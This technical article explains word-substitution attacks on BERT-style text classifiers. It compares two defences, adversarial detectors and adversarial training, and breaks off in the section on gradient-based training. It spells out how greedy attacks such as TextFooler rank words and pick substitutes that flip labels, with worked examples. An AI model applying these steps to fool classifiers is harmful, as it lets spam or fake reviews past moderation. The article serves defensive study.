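# Detecting adversarial text or training against it: how the two defences compare on word-substitution attacks

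## Word-substitution attacks and the two defences

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, news articles by topic, or e-mails into spam and ordinary mail. Researchers usually build one from a neural network, often Google's 2018 language model BERT, by training it further on thousands of labelled texts. Such classifiers label about nine in ten film reviews correctly on standard test collections, but changing one word can reverse their answer. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a BERT classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect".

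In a word-substitution attack, the attacker searches for a few word replacements that keep a text's meaning but change the label a classifier gives it. The altered text is called an adversarial text, and the classifier under attack is the victim model. Spammers, sellers of fake reviews and publishers of invented news all have a motive to try it. Defenders have two main options. They can add a detector, a separate component that judges whether an attacker has altered the input, and leave the victim model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. Or they can use adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked or perturbed texts with their correct labels so that it labels such texts correctly in future.

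### A greedy attack on a film review

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, one of the best-known attacks. It is a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker cannot look inside the victim model but can submit any text and see the label and confidence scores. The search is greedy, so it replaces one word at a time with the best available substitute and never revisits a choice.

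Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, report a classifier's raw scores for a short, hostile film review before and after an attack that replaced two of its words. The review opens with "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and later calls the film "a sick joke". Before the attack, the scores were 3.44 for "negative" and −3.46 for "positive", which converts to 99.9% confidence in the correct label. These scores are enough to follow the steps of a TextFooler-style attack.

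The attacker begins by finding out which words the label depends on. This takes one query per word: remove the word, submit what remains, and record how far the score of the correct label falls. If F is that score and X the text, then

importance of w = F(X) − F(X without w).

If removing a word is enough to flip the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves the word further up the list. Mosca and colleagues replace the word with an unknown-word marker instead of deleting it, but their measurement is similar. Without "worst", the score for "negative" drops from 3.44 to 1.68, an importance of 1.76. The drop is 0.10 for "sick", 0.04 for "absolutely" and 0.03 for "realized". So the attacker starts with "worst", then moves on to "sick", and skips function words such as "the".

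Choosing words by this ranking makes the attack much more effective. On a collection of one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

TextFooler then finds candidate replacements for the top word using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that put words of similar meaning close together. These embeddings also place antonyms far apart, which matters when the task is to tell praise from blame. TextFooler keeps up to 50 of the nearest neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original word is at least 0.7, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

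The attacker then filters the list with two checks. A candidate must be the same part of speech as the word it replaces, so that the grammar mostly survives. The whole text must also stay close to the original, which the attacker measures with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that turns a passage into a list of numbers. The second check weakens the attack. Without it, accuracy on the one-sentence reviews would have fallen to 6.2% instead of 11.5%. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that the words that pass often do not keep the meaning.

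Finally, the attacker tries each surviving candidate in the text. If any of them flip the label, the attacker picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. If none does, the attacker keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves to the next word on the list. In the example review, the attacker changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly". This produced scores of −1.85 for "negative" and 2.17 for "positive", or about 98% confidence in the wrong label. Both swaps seem to have been necessary, since blanking out either new word brings the label back to "negative". A person reading "the tough trash I have ever seen" will find the English odd but is unlikely to take it for praise.

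These attacks take many queries. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries against BERT for reviews of about 20 words, and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words.

### The four standard attacks

Four greedy attacks recur throughout the literature on both defences, and they differ mainly in how they rank words and where they find replacements.

- PWWS, from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and ranks each word by its importance multiplied by the damage that its best synonym does.
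- TextFooler ranks words by deletion alone and takes its replacements from neighbouring word embeddings.
- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, ranks words by masking them and takes replacements from BERT's own predictions for each position, with the original word left in place.
- BAE, from Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, ranks by deletion, hides the chosen word and lets BERT fill the gap from the context.

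The source of the replacement words affects the text an attack produces. BERT predicts words that fit the sentence, and these can include antonyms as well as synonyms. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that in "the food was good", it may well suggest replacing "good" with "bad". BERT-Attack therefore uses a dictionary to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks, while BAE relies on a sentence-similarity check. Embedding neighbours are chosen without regard to context, so they may not fit the sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested both approaches on "This film offers many delights and surprises". TextFooler, which uses embedding neighbours, produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", and BAE, which uses BERT, produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". The classifier labelled both versions negative. A detector that looks for out-of-place words would have much less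 evidence of an attack in BAE's version.

These attacks are six or seven years old, but researchers still use them as benchmarks. *destroR*, a 2025 study of Bangla classifiers, describes TextFooler and BAE as standard baselines. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), BAE reduced one classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 27.6%, while the paper's new attack reduced it to 5.8% but changed nearly twice as many words.

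Larger models are still vulnerable to these attacks. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) attacked classifiers they had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5, a family of large language models. Their method runs up to three existing attacks in turn on the same text, uses only the classifier's final label and not its confidence scores, and changes at most a tenth of the words. It still succeeded on 41% to 64% of the texts, depending on the dataset.

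### A label or an alarm

Suppose someone submits the altered review, with "tough" and "silly" in it, to two websites that sort reviews automatically. The first uses an adversarially trained classifier, which labels the review "negative" or "positive" as it would any other text. If the label is "negative", the defence has worked, and nobody needs to know there was an attack. If it is "positive", the attack has succeeded, and nothing marks the review as suspect.

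The second website has kept its original classifier, which still returns "positive", and added a detector. The detector scores how suspicious the text looks and compares the score with a threshold. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the outcome as a function D(x) that equals 1 for an adversarial text and 0 for a clean one. A plain detector returns only this value, which doesn't indicate whether the reviewer liked the film.

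The website must therefore decide what to do with a flagged review. It could reject the review, hold it for a human moderator, or publish it but leave it out of the film's average rating. Some detectors also supply a restored label, which replaces the victim model's answer, for instance after changing the suspicious words back. The right choice depends on whom a mistake would harm. Rejection takes the website little effort but penalizes honest reviewers with an unusual vocabulary, whereas a moderator will correct most false alarms if there are not too many.

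Raina and Gales (2022), in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection*, make the same division between methods that modify the model and methods that add an external detector to a trained model. They note that developers often prefer detectors for systems already in use because they require no retraining. The two approaches produce different outputs and so make different kinds of error. A retrained classifier can only assign the wrong label, while a detector can miss an altered text or flag an unaltered one, and neither of these errors translates directly into a wrong label. This is the main reason the two defences are hard to compare, and it has led researchers to use different measures for each.

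### What the usual measures count

One invented test illustrates all but the last of them. A classifier labels 920 of 1,000 film reviews correctly. An attacker tries to flip the classifier's label on each of those 920 and succeeds on 690. A detector then receives the 690 adversarial texts mixed with their 690 originals, and flags 552 of the adversarial texts and 69 of the originals.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
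|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of unaltered texts that the classifier labels correctly | 920 of 1,000 = 92% |
| Accuracy under attack | Share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacker has tried to change them | 230 of 1,000 = 23% |
| Attack success rate | Share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors | 690 of 920 = 75% |
| Detection recall | Share of adversarial texts that the detector flags | 552 of 690 = 80% |
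| False alarm rate | Share of unaltered texts that the detector flags | 69 of 690 = 10% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of alarms that are justified | Precision 552 of 621 = 89%, recall 80%, F1 = 0.84 |
| AUC | Chance that a random adversarial text gets a higher suspicion score than a random unaltered one | Adversarial texts score 0.9 and 0.4, unaltered ones 0.6 and 0.1: 3 of 4 pairs in the right order = 0.75 |

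Work on adversarial training mostly reports the first three. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, a 2025 defence paper, for example, gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The attack success rate, which some papers call the fooling rate, can be calculated from those two. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a benchmark of text defences, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested an undefended BERT classifier on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews. Its clean accuracy was 92.1% and its accuracy under TextFooler was 10.3%. Dividing the drop of 81.8 percentage points by the clean accuracy gives the success rate of 88.8% that they report. The divisor is clean accuracy because an attack can only succeed on texts that the classifier originally got right.

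The last four measures apply to detectors. Lowering a detector's threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate, because it flags more adversarial texts and more clean ones. Recall therefore means little unless it is reported with the false alarm rate. F1 measures performance at one threshold, while AUC summarizes it across all thresholds.

Another weakness of F1 is that it depends on the proportion of adversarial texts in the test. Detector studies commonly use equal numbers of altered and original texts. *RedHerring Attack*, a 2025 study of how reliable detectors are, used 1,000 of each on most of its datasets and found accuracies of 80% to 90% for FGWS, a detector based on word frequencies. Few websites would face attacks on half of their incoming texts. If one text in every hundred were adversarial, the detector in the table would still have a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate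 of 10%, but among 10,000 texts it would raise 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Its precision would fall to about 7%, and its F1 would fall from 0.84 to 0.14.

Two published results, both for TextFooler on IMDB reviews, show why the defences are hard to compare. In the 2021 benchmark, adding adversarial texts to the training data raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 10.3% to 19.0%, and the best training method reached 45.3%. Mosca and colleagues report a recall of 97.3% and an F1 of 94.2% for their detector, tested on attacks against a smaller relative of BERT. The detector's higher scores are not directly comparable with the benchmark's, because accuracy under attack is the share of reviews that end up with the correct label, while recall is the share of adversarial reviews that the detector flags. Recall would be the same whether the website then restored the right label to every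 flagged review or threw them all away.

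## How detectors recognise substituted words

The second website's detector receives only the altered review, not the original with "worst" and "sick", so it must find traces of the attack in the submitted text or in the victim model's response to it. Some detectors look for rare words, some make further edits and check whether the label changes back, and some look for unusual values inside the network.

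The results in this section come from static tests, in which researchers attack an undefended victim model and then run the detector on the resulting texts. The attacker does not try to evade detection, and attackers who do can weaken some of these signals considerably.

### Rare words

Word-substitution attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured this by counting how often each word occurs in the classifier's training texts. When they ran the PWWS attack on IMDB reviews, the words it removed had a mean log frequency of 6.9 (about 1,000 occurrences), while the replacements averaged 4.4 (about 80).

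The gap seems to come more from the dictionary than from the attacker's search. It was even wider, at 7.6 against 3.4, when Mozes and colleagues replaced random words with random synonyms. Most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word, so almost any replacement makes a text's vocabulary more unusual.

Their detector, FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions), reverses this change and measures the effect on the classifier:

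1. Find every word in the text X whose log frequency is below a threshold δ.
2. For each of these words, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours among word embeddings. Insert the most frequent candidate if it is more common than the word already there. The result is a reworded text X′.
3. Run the classifier on both texts and compare its confidence in y, the label that it gave to X.
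4. Flag the text if f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ, where f(X)_y is the confidence in y and γ is a second threshold.

One example in the FGWS paper is the short review "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". A classifier built from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, rated it positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the classifier switched to negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS replaced the two rare words with "smart" and "sweet", which happened to be the original words, and confidence in the negative label fell to 0.1%.

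FGWS needs only black-box access to the classifier and word counts from its training texts. It has no network to train, but it needs some adversarial texts for choosing δ. Mozes and colleagues made these with a simple synonym attack on validation texts, and set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. Against PWWS on IMDB, FGWS had a recall of 76.4% and a false alarm rate of 9.3%. On SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, its recall was 65.6% and its false alarm rate was 11.4%.

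Classifying the reworded text can also recover the correct label. On IMDB reviews, the classifier's accuracy was 41.0% after the PWWS attack and rose to 75.4% after FGWS reworded the attacked texts. Rewording unaltered reviews lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2.

Word rarity is a much weaker signal for attacks such as BAE, whose replacements need not be rare. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) tested the frequency-based detector FGWS on attacks against BERT at a 10% false alarm rate. On IMDB, it detected 88.2% of PWWS examples but only 62.1% of BAE examples. On the shorter SST-2 texts, it detected only 34.7% of BAE examples.

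### Reactions to further edits

Other detectors rely on the fact that an adversarial text usually lies close to the decision boundary, the line between one label and another. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, give two reasons for this. Training reduces the classifier's error on ordinary texts and so tends to move them away from the boundary. An attacker normally stops searching as soon as the label flips, which leaves the adversarial text just across the boundary. A further edit may be enough to restore the original label.

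**WDR removes one word at a time.** Mosca and colleagues call their measure the word-level differential reaction. For each word xᵢ, it is

WDR(xᵢ) = f(x without xᵢ)_y* − max f(x without xᵢ)_y, over all labels y other than y*.

Here f gives the classifier's raw scores, and y* is the label it assigned to the complete text. WDR is therefore the lead that this label still has over its nearest rival when the word is missing. A negative value means that removing the word changes the label. These are the values for the film review from the previous section:

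| Word removed | Original review, labelled "negative" | Altered review, labelled "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing "tough" gives scores of −1.50 for "positive" and 2.14 for "negative", so the lead of "positive" is −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64. Even words that the attacker did not change matter more in the altered review than in the original. Removing "absolutely" barely affects the original, but in the altered review it cuts the wrong label's lead from 4.02 to 0.79.

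The detector sorts the WDR values for all the words in a text and passes the list to XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 1,500 IMDB reviews and 1,500 adversarial versions made with PWWS. They also tried five other kinds of model, and all six reached an F1 between 90.4% and 92.4%. The choice of model made so little difference that most of the useful information must be in the WDR values.

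WDR needs labelled adversarial texts for training, but only black-box access to the victim model. When Mosca and colleagues trained and tested WDR on the same dataset and attack, its F1 was 92.1% on IMDB and 93.6% on AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics. FGWS scored 89.5% on both. Operators can also adjust WDR's threshold. In one IMDB test, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.15 raised recall from 95.2% to 98.4%, but also raised false alarms from 10.5% to 17.7%.

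Short texts cause problems because the label may depend on a single word even when nobody has altered the text. If a reviewer writes only "a dull film", removing "dull" takes away the only basis for a negative label, just as removing an attacker's substituted word would. Mosca and colleagues say this is probably why their detector did worse on short reviews.

RS&V rewords the text at random and takes a vote. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) reasoned that an attacker's replacements work as a combination, which random changes are likely to break. They first tested this on 1,000 AG News texts and adversarial versions made with TextFooler. When they blanked out 40% of the words at random, the classifier still labelled over 90% of the original texts correctly, and it now labelled about half of the adversarial ones correctly.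 Random synonyms worked better than blanks because they preserved more of the meaning.

Randomized Substitution and Vote (RS&V) makes 25 copies of the submitted text. In each copy, it replaces 60% of the words with random synonyms, or 80% for long IMDB reviews, but leaves the most common words in the language unchanged. It then adds up the classifier's scores for each label across the copies. If the label with the highest total differs from the one the classifier gave the submitted text, RS&V flags the text as adversarial and returns the highest-scoring label as the restored label.

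The copies do not have to read well. In one example, TextFooler altered a news item about a security flaw in web browsers, and the classifier changed its label from "Sci/Tech" to "World". One of the random copies replaced "puts users at risk" with "blue users at risk", but the vote still returned "Sci/Tech" with 93.6% confidence. Odd synonyms appear in different places in different copies, so their effects tend to cancel out, whereas the attacker chose every replacement to push towards the same wrong label.

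RS&V requires no training and only needs to query the classifier and see its output scores. Wang and colleagues report how often the complete system returns the right label, including labels it restores, for 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives their results for BERT, with averages over five attacks. The Yahoo! Answers dataset contains questions on ten topics.

| Dataset and defence | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Average accuracy on attacked texts |
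|---|---|---|
| IMDB, no defence | 91.9% | 14.6% |
| IMDB, FGWS | 92.5% | 82.0% |
| IMDB, RS&V | 92.1% | 88.7% |
| Yahoo! Answers, no defence | 76.7% | 15.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers, FGWS | 75.7% | 63.8% |
| Yahoo! Answers, RS&V | 75.8% | 69.5% |

Voting restores the label using the same classifier, so it cannot do much better where that classifier performs poorly on ordinary texts, as on Yahoo! Answers. Across all datasets, attacks and classifiers, RS&V's F1 ranged from 86.7%, for PWWS on Yahoo! Answers with RoBERTa, to 97.4%.

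**RTD-Guard masks words that look out of place.** WDR tests every word and RS&V chooses words at random, but Zhu and colleagues use a network already trained to spot replaced words. This network is the discriminator from ELECTRA, a language model trained with two networks. A generator fills gaps in a text with plausible tokens (words or parts of words), and the discriminator classifies each token in the resulting text as original or replaced. This training task is called "replaced token detection", or RTD.

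RTD-Guard uses the finished discriminator without any further training. It masks the five tokens that the discriminator rates most likely to be replacements, then runs the victim model on the submitted text x and the masked text xᵐ. With c as the label of the submitted text, the suspicion score is

S = (f(x)_c − f(xᵐ)_c)².

The default threshold is 0.09, so the detector raises an alarm when confidence in the label changes by more than 0.3.

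RTD-Guard's five masks can restore the original label without covering every substituted word. In a news item about an Olympic cycling race, the attacker replaced eleven words, turning "road cycling" into "routing bicycles" and "women" into "females". The classifier's label changed from "Sports" to "Sci/Tech", with 63% confidence. RTD-Guard masked "females", "capita", "experiments", "Clinics" and most of "Domingos" but left "routing bicycles" and several other replacements in place. The classifier then labelled the item "Sports" again, with 98% confidence.

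Zhu and colleagues argue that looking for odd words is safer than looking for important ones. In an unaltered review, the important words carry the opinion, so masking them may change the label and cause a false alarm. The odd words are more often names or rare terms that have little influence on the label. In their tests, GradMask, a detector that ranks words by importance, performed worse as it masked more words, mainly because it raised more false alarms. RTD-Guard's performance stayed stable or improved.

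RTD-Guard needs black-box access with confidence scores but doesn't need adversarial texts for training. Zhu and colleagues tested it on four attacks against BERT, using IMDB, AG News and Yelp restaurant reviews. At a false alarm rate of 10%, its recall was between 96.3% and 100%. It had the best F1 and AUC of the seven detectors compared in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was IMDB with TF-adj, a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on meaning and grammar.

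ELECTRA's discriminator has a recall of about 98% for BAE on both IMDB and AG News, even though BAE chooses words that fit the sentence. This is probably because BAE and ELECTRA's generator both hide a word and let a language model fill the gap, so the discriminator has seen a great many similar replacements in training. Model size also matters, as recall for BAE on AG News fell from 98.1% to 90.9% with the smallest version of ELECTRA.

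The method's main limitation, according to Zhu and colleagues, is that the discriminator must match the language of the text. Their datasets have median lengths of 44 to 161 words, so the results do not cover single-sentence texts like those in SST-2, where five masks would hide a large part of the text.

**GPS measures how far the whole representation moves.** Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, observe the network's internal values instead of its final scores. They represent a text by a single vector e, the average of the vectors that the victim model's last layer produces for its tokens. GPS masks one word at a time and measures the cosine distance between the old and new vectors:

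s = 1 − cos(e, e with the word masked).

The paper's extended version, Tuck and Verma (2025), uses the example "The film was severely awful". Masking "awful" gives a distance of 0.014. After the attacker changes "awful" to "terrible", masking "terrible" gives a distance of 0.028.

GPS makes this measurement for the 20 most important words in each text. It ranks words by their gradients, which indicate how much a small change in a word's embedding would affect the classifier's error. A small recurrent network then processes the distances and importance scores in word order and classifies the text as adversarial or not. The method requires labelled adversarial texts and white-box access, meaning access to the victim model's internal values and gradients. Tuck and Verma generated 5,000 training texts for each combination of dataset, model and attack, half of them adversarial.

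On average, masking a word moved the representation of an adversarial text about 1.9 times as far as that of an unaltered one. The ratio was almost the same for randomly chosen words (1.88) as for words chosen by gradients (1.93), so the instability affects the whole text and not just the replaced words. Choosing words by gradients still made detection much more accurate, at 86% to 92% against TextFooler compared with 73% to 85% for random words. Part of this gain may come from the importance scores themselves, because the random version gives every chosen word the same score, so the recurrent network has less information.

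The paper's abstract reports detection accuracy of over 85%, but GPS passed 85% in only one of the six BERT-Attack settings, compared with all six TextFooler settings. Its accuracy across the BERT-Attack settings ranged from 75.5% to 87.0%. At least one other detector beat it in each of these settings, though twice by only 0.1 percentage points. In the other four, the Zheng and colleagues detector did better than GPS. It searches for the small change in a text's embeddings that most increases the classifier's error.

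### Positions in the network's representation

The last two detectors run the unedited text through the victim model once and examine the vector that the model computes just before assigning a label.

RDE (robust density estimation), from Yoo and colleagues, learns where the vectors of ordinary texts lie and flags texts that fall outside those regions. The reasoning is that the classifier learned from ordinary texts, so an altered text is likely to produce a combination of values that its training texts rarely did. For each label, RDE fits a multivariate normal distribution to the vectors of the training texts. The density at a vector z is proportional to

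exp(−½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where μ is the centre of the label's texts and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how they spread out around it. A low density marks a text as suspicious.

Fitting this distribution directly works poorly. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and the texts hardly vary in some of them, so the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ contains huge and unreliable values. A few unusual training texts can also distort both μ and Σ. RDE therefore first reduces the vectors to 100 dimensions with kernel principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It then estimates μ and Σ from the most tightly grouped subset of texts. For TextFooler attacks on IMDB, fitting the distribution directly gave a recall of 86.3% at a false alarm rate of 10%. Reducing the dimensions raised recall to 96.3%, and using only the subset to estimate μ and Σ added another 0.3 percentage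 points.

RDE requires white-box access and the classifier's original training texts, but no adversarial texts. It had the highest AUC of the compared methods in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. It was less reliable on short texts. In attacks on BERT with SST-2, its recall was 66.1% for TextFooler, 54.3% for PWWS and 48.0% for BAE. FGWS had a recall of 79.9% for PWWS on the same dataset, which suggests that rare words can still reveal an attack when the sentence is too short for the other signals to work well.

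The residue detector from Raina and Gales is much simpler. It takes the vector F(x) that the network uses as a summary of the text and calculates

P(adversarial) = σ(W·F(x) + b),

where σ converts any number into a probability. The detector has only 769 parameters, one weight for each of the 768 dimensions and the constant b.

Raina and Gales explain why such a small model can work. A well-trained network concentrates the information it needs to choose a label in a few directions of the vector space. An attacker has to shift the text along those directions to change the label, but replacing words also shifts it along others that the classifier hardly uses, and this leftover shift is the "residue". To check this, they ordered the directions by how much the data vary along them and kept only five neighbouring ones at a time. On a Twitter dataset, the classifier worked best with the first few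 directions, while the detector worked best with those from about the fifth to the tenth.

The detector needs white-box access to the vectors and an adversarial version of every training text. Its F1 was 0.91 on IMDB, 0.84 on Twitter, 0.95 on AG News and 0.80 on DBpedia's encyclopedia entries. On DBpedia, FGWS scored slightly higher, at 0.82, and a method that measures the classifier's uncertainty scored 0.90. The detector also scored 0.99 on transcripts of spoken English tests, but the attacker there added the same three words to the end of every answer instead of substituting words.

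The attacks in these tests also replaced an unusually large number of words. On AG News, Raina and Gales set the attack to replace 40 words, although Wang and colleagues count only 38 in the dataset's average text. Replacing so many words should leave more traces for the detector to find. On Twitter, the F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.80 when the attack replaced three words instead of six, so the AG News results may overstate how well the detector would find a two-word change.

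### Results from one paper to the next

The papers use different attacks, victim models and thresholds, so the fairest comparison comes from tests that one group ran on the same texts. Zhu and colleagues tested four of the detectors this way, using a benchmark that Yoo and colleagues had published. The table gives recall at a 10% false alarm rate for attacks on BERT with IMDB reviews.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
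|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 84.6% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| RDE | 96.6% | 88.2% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| WDR | 97.6% | 92.5% | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| RTD-Guard | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |

FGWS is clearly behind on BAE and TF-adj. The other three are close together on most attacks, and RTD-Guard's main advantage is on PWWS.

One detector's results can differ more between papers than the results of different detectors differ within the table. For TextFooler attacks on BERT with IMDB reviews, FGWS has an F1 of 93.2% in Wang and colleagues' tests, 87.1% in Yoo and colleagues' and 69.7% in Zheng and colleagues'. Different thresholds may explain some of the differences in F1, but not differences in AUC. For TF-adj attacks on AG News, RDE has an AUC of 97.5% in Yoo and colleagues' own paper and 67.0% in Zheng and colleagues' tests. If one detector scores a few points higher than another tested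 in a different paper, that is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

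## How adversarial training changes the classifier

The first website uses adversarial training, which changes the classifier's weights so that swapping "worst" for "tough" no longer changes the label.

Ordinary training assigns each training text a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the confidence in the correct label. For the film review, the scores that Mosca and colleagues report convert to a loss of 0.001 before the attack and 4.04 after it. The classifier has almost nothing left to learn from the original review but a great deal to learn from the altered one. Adversarial training therefore searches for high-loss versions of the training texts and trains on those. Its objective is

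min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_{x′∈S(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

- θ stands for the classifier's weights, and f_θ for the classifier with those weights.
- (x, y) is a text and its correct label from the training data D, and E is the average over all such pairs.
- S(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the defender wants to cover, such as every text that results from replacing words with listed synonyms.
- L is the loss.

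The inner maximization finds the altered version with the highest loss, as an attacker would. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to make that loss small.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Yoo and Qi (2021) point out in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that a text of N words with M substitutes for each has (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions. A 20-word review with eight substitutes per word has about 10¹⁹, and the worst one changes whenever the weights do. Practical methods approximate the search, and they differ mainly in whether they search among real texts, in the space between the embeddings of synonyms, or in any direction around the text's own embeddings.

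### Generating altered texts during training

The most direct approach is to attack the classifier while it is still learning. Yoo and Qi's method, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on the unaltered texts for one epoch, which is one pass through the training data.
2. Shuffle the texts and attack the current classifier until the successful adversarial texts amount to 20% of the training set. Skip any text on which the attack fails.
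3. Train for another epoch on the original and adversarial texts together, giving both losses equal weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice more.

Each round of adversarial training attacks the classifier's latest weights, so the new adversarial texts target weaknesses it still has. A fixed batch made once against the original model cannot do this.

TextFooler would be a slow attack to run inside this loop, since it needs one query per word just to rank the words. A2T ranks them by gradient, as the detector GPS does:

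importance of w = ‖∇_e L‖₁,

where e is the embedding of w, ∇_e L is the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. One run forwards and backwards through the network gives the importance of every word at once. Switching TextFooler to gradient ranking roughly halved the time it took to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. A2T also replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder with a smaller network that needs about a tenth of the memory.

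Training BERT on adversarial examples from A2T cut that attack's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 12.7%. The success rate of TextFooler, which was not used in training, fell less, from 85.0% to 66.0%. Attacking 20% of the training set produced a more robust classifier than attacking larger shares.

Yoo and Qi also measured how adversarial training changed the distance between BERT's summary vector for an original text and its vector for the adversarial version, using six attacks on four datasets. The average distance fell in every case, so a word swap is less likely to move a text across the decision boundary.

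### Searching the space between synonyms

A2T can train on only a small sample of the possible texts. Other methods treat the synonyms of a word as points in the embedding space and search their whole convex hull, which is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points (a triangle for three words). Within this region, they can follow gradients instead of trying one word after another.

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, use this idea in a method called ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination). Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the synonyms' embeddings:

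v̂ = Σⱼ wⱼ v(sⱼ), with wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1,

where v(sⱼ) is the embedding of synonym sⱼ. ASCC calculates the weights with a softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive ones that add up to 1. The search can therefore move freely without ever leaving the hull.

Most points in the hull don't correspond to a word. A blend of 40% "tough", 35% "awful" and 25% "poor" might raise the loss, but an attacker can't enter it as text. ASCC discourages such blends by subtracting a penalty proportional to the entropy of the weights, −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ, which is zero when one word has all the weight. In one test, the penalty raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7% and also raised clean accuracy slightly. Once the search has found a bad point, training penalises errors on the original text and any difference between the classifier's predictions for the original and the bad point.

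The shape of the search region seems to matter a great deal. Dong and colleagues compared ASCC with methods that search a ball around the text's embeddings or a box around the synonyms. A ball can miss some synonyms, while a box covers them all but includes much irrelevant space. The team trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, on IMDB reviews and attacked it with PWWS. Its accuracy under attack was 0.2% with no defence, 11.7% with the ball, 59.6% with the box and 77.1% with ASCC's hull. The methods also differ in other ways, so the shape may not explain the whole gap.

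Much of the protection comes from the word embeddings, which ASCC adjusts along with the rest of the network. When Dong and colleagues put these embeddings into an ordinary LSTM with no other defence, its accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 73.4%.

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE). During training, DNE starts from a random point in each word's hull, takes several gradient steps towards higher loss and trains the classifier on every point along the way. At test time, it replaces each word's embedding with random blends of that word and its synonyms, averages the classifier's predictions over 16 such versions and returns the label with the highest score. DNE also enlarges the hull to include synonyms of synonyms, because the attacker may already have changed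 a word. If "worst" has become "tough", the blends will include synonyms of "tough" that are not synonyms of "worst", and the classifier needs to have trained on those too.

The averaging resembles the vote in the detector RS&V, but most of DNE's robustness comes from training. Zhou and colleagues removed one component at a time and attacked the result with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the most promising altered texts. Under this attack, the complete method was 75.4% accurate on IMDB. Accuracy fell by 45.0 percentage points without the synonyms of synonyms and by 34.6 without the gradient search, but by only 9.4 without the averaging.

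### Following gradients away from the text

Both hull methods need a list of synonyms. A third family of methods does without one by adding a small perturbation δ to the text's embeddings X, in whatever direction increases the loss. The inner maximum becomes

max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y),

where ‖δ‖ is the overall size of the perturbation and ε is its limit. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

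δ ← Π( δ + α g / ‖g‖ ).

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, α is the step length, and Π moves δ back to the limit if a step takes it past.

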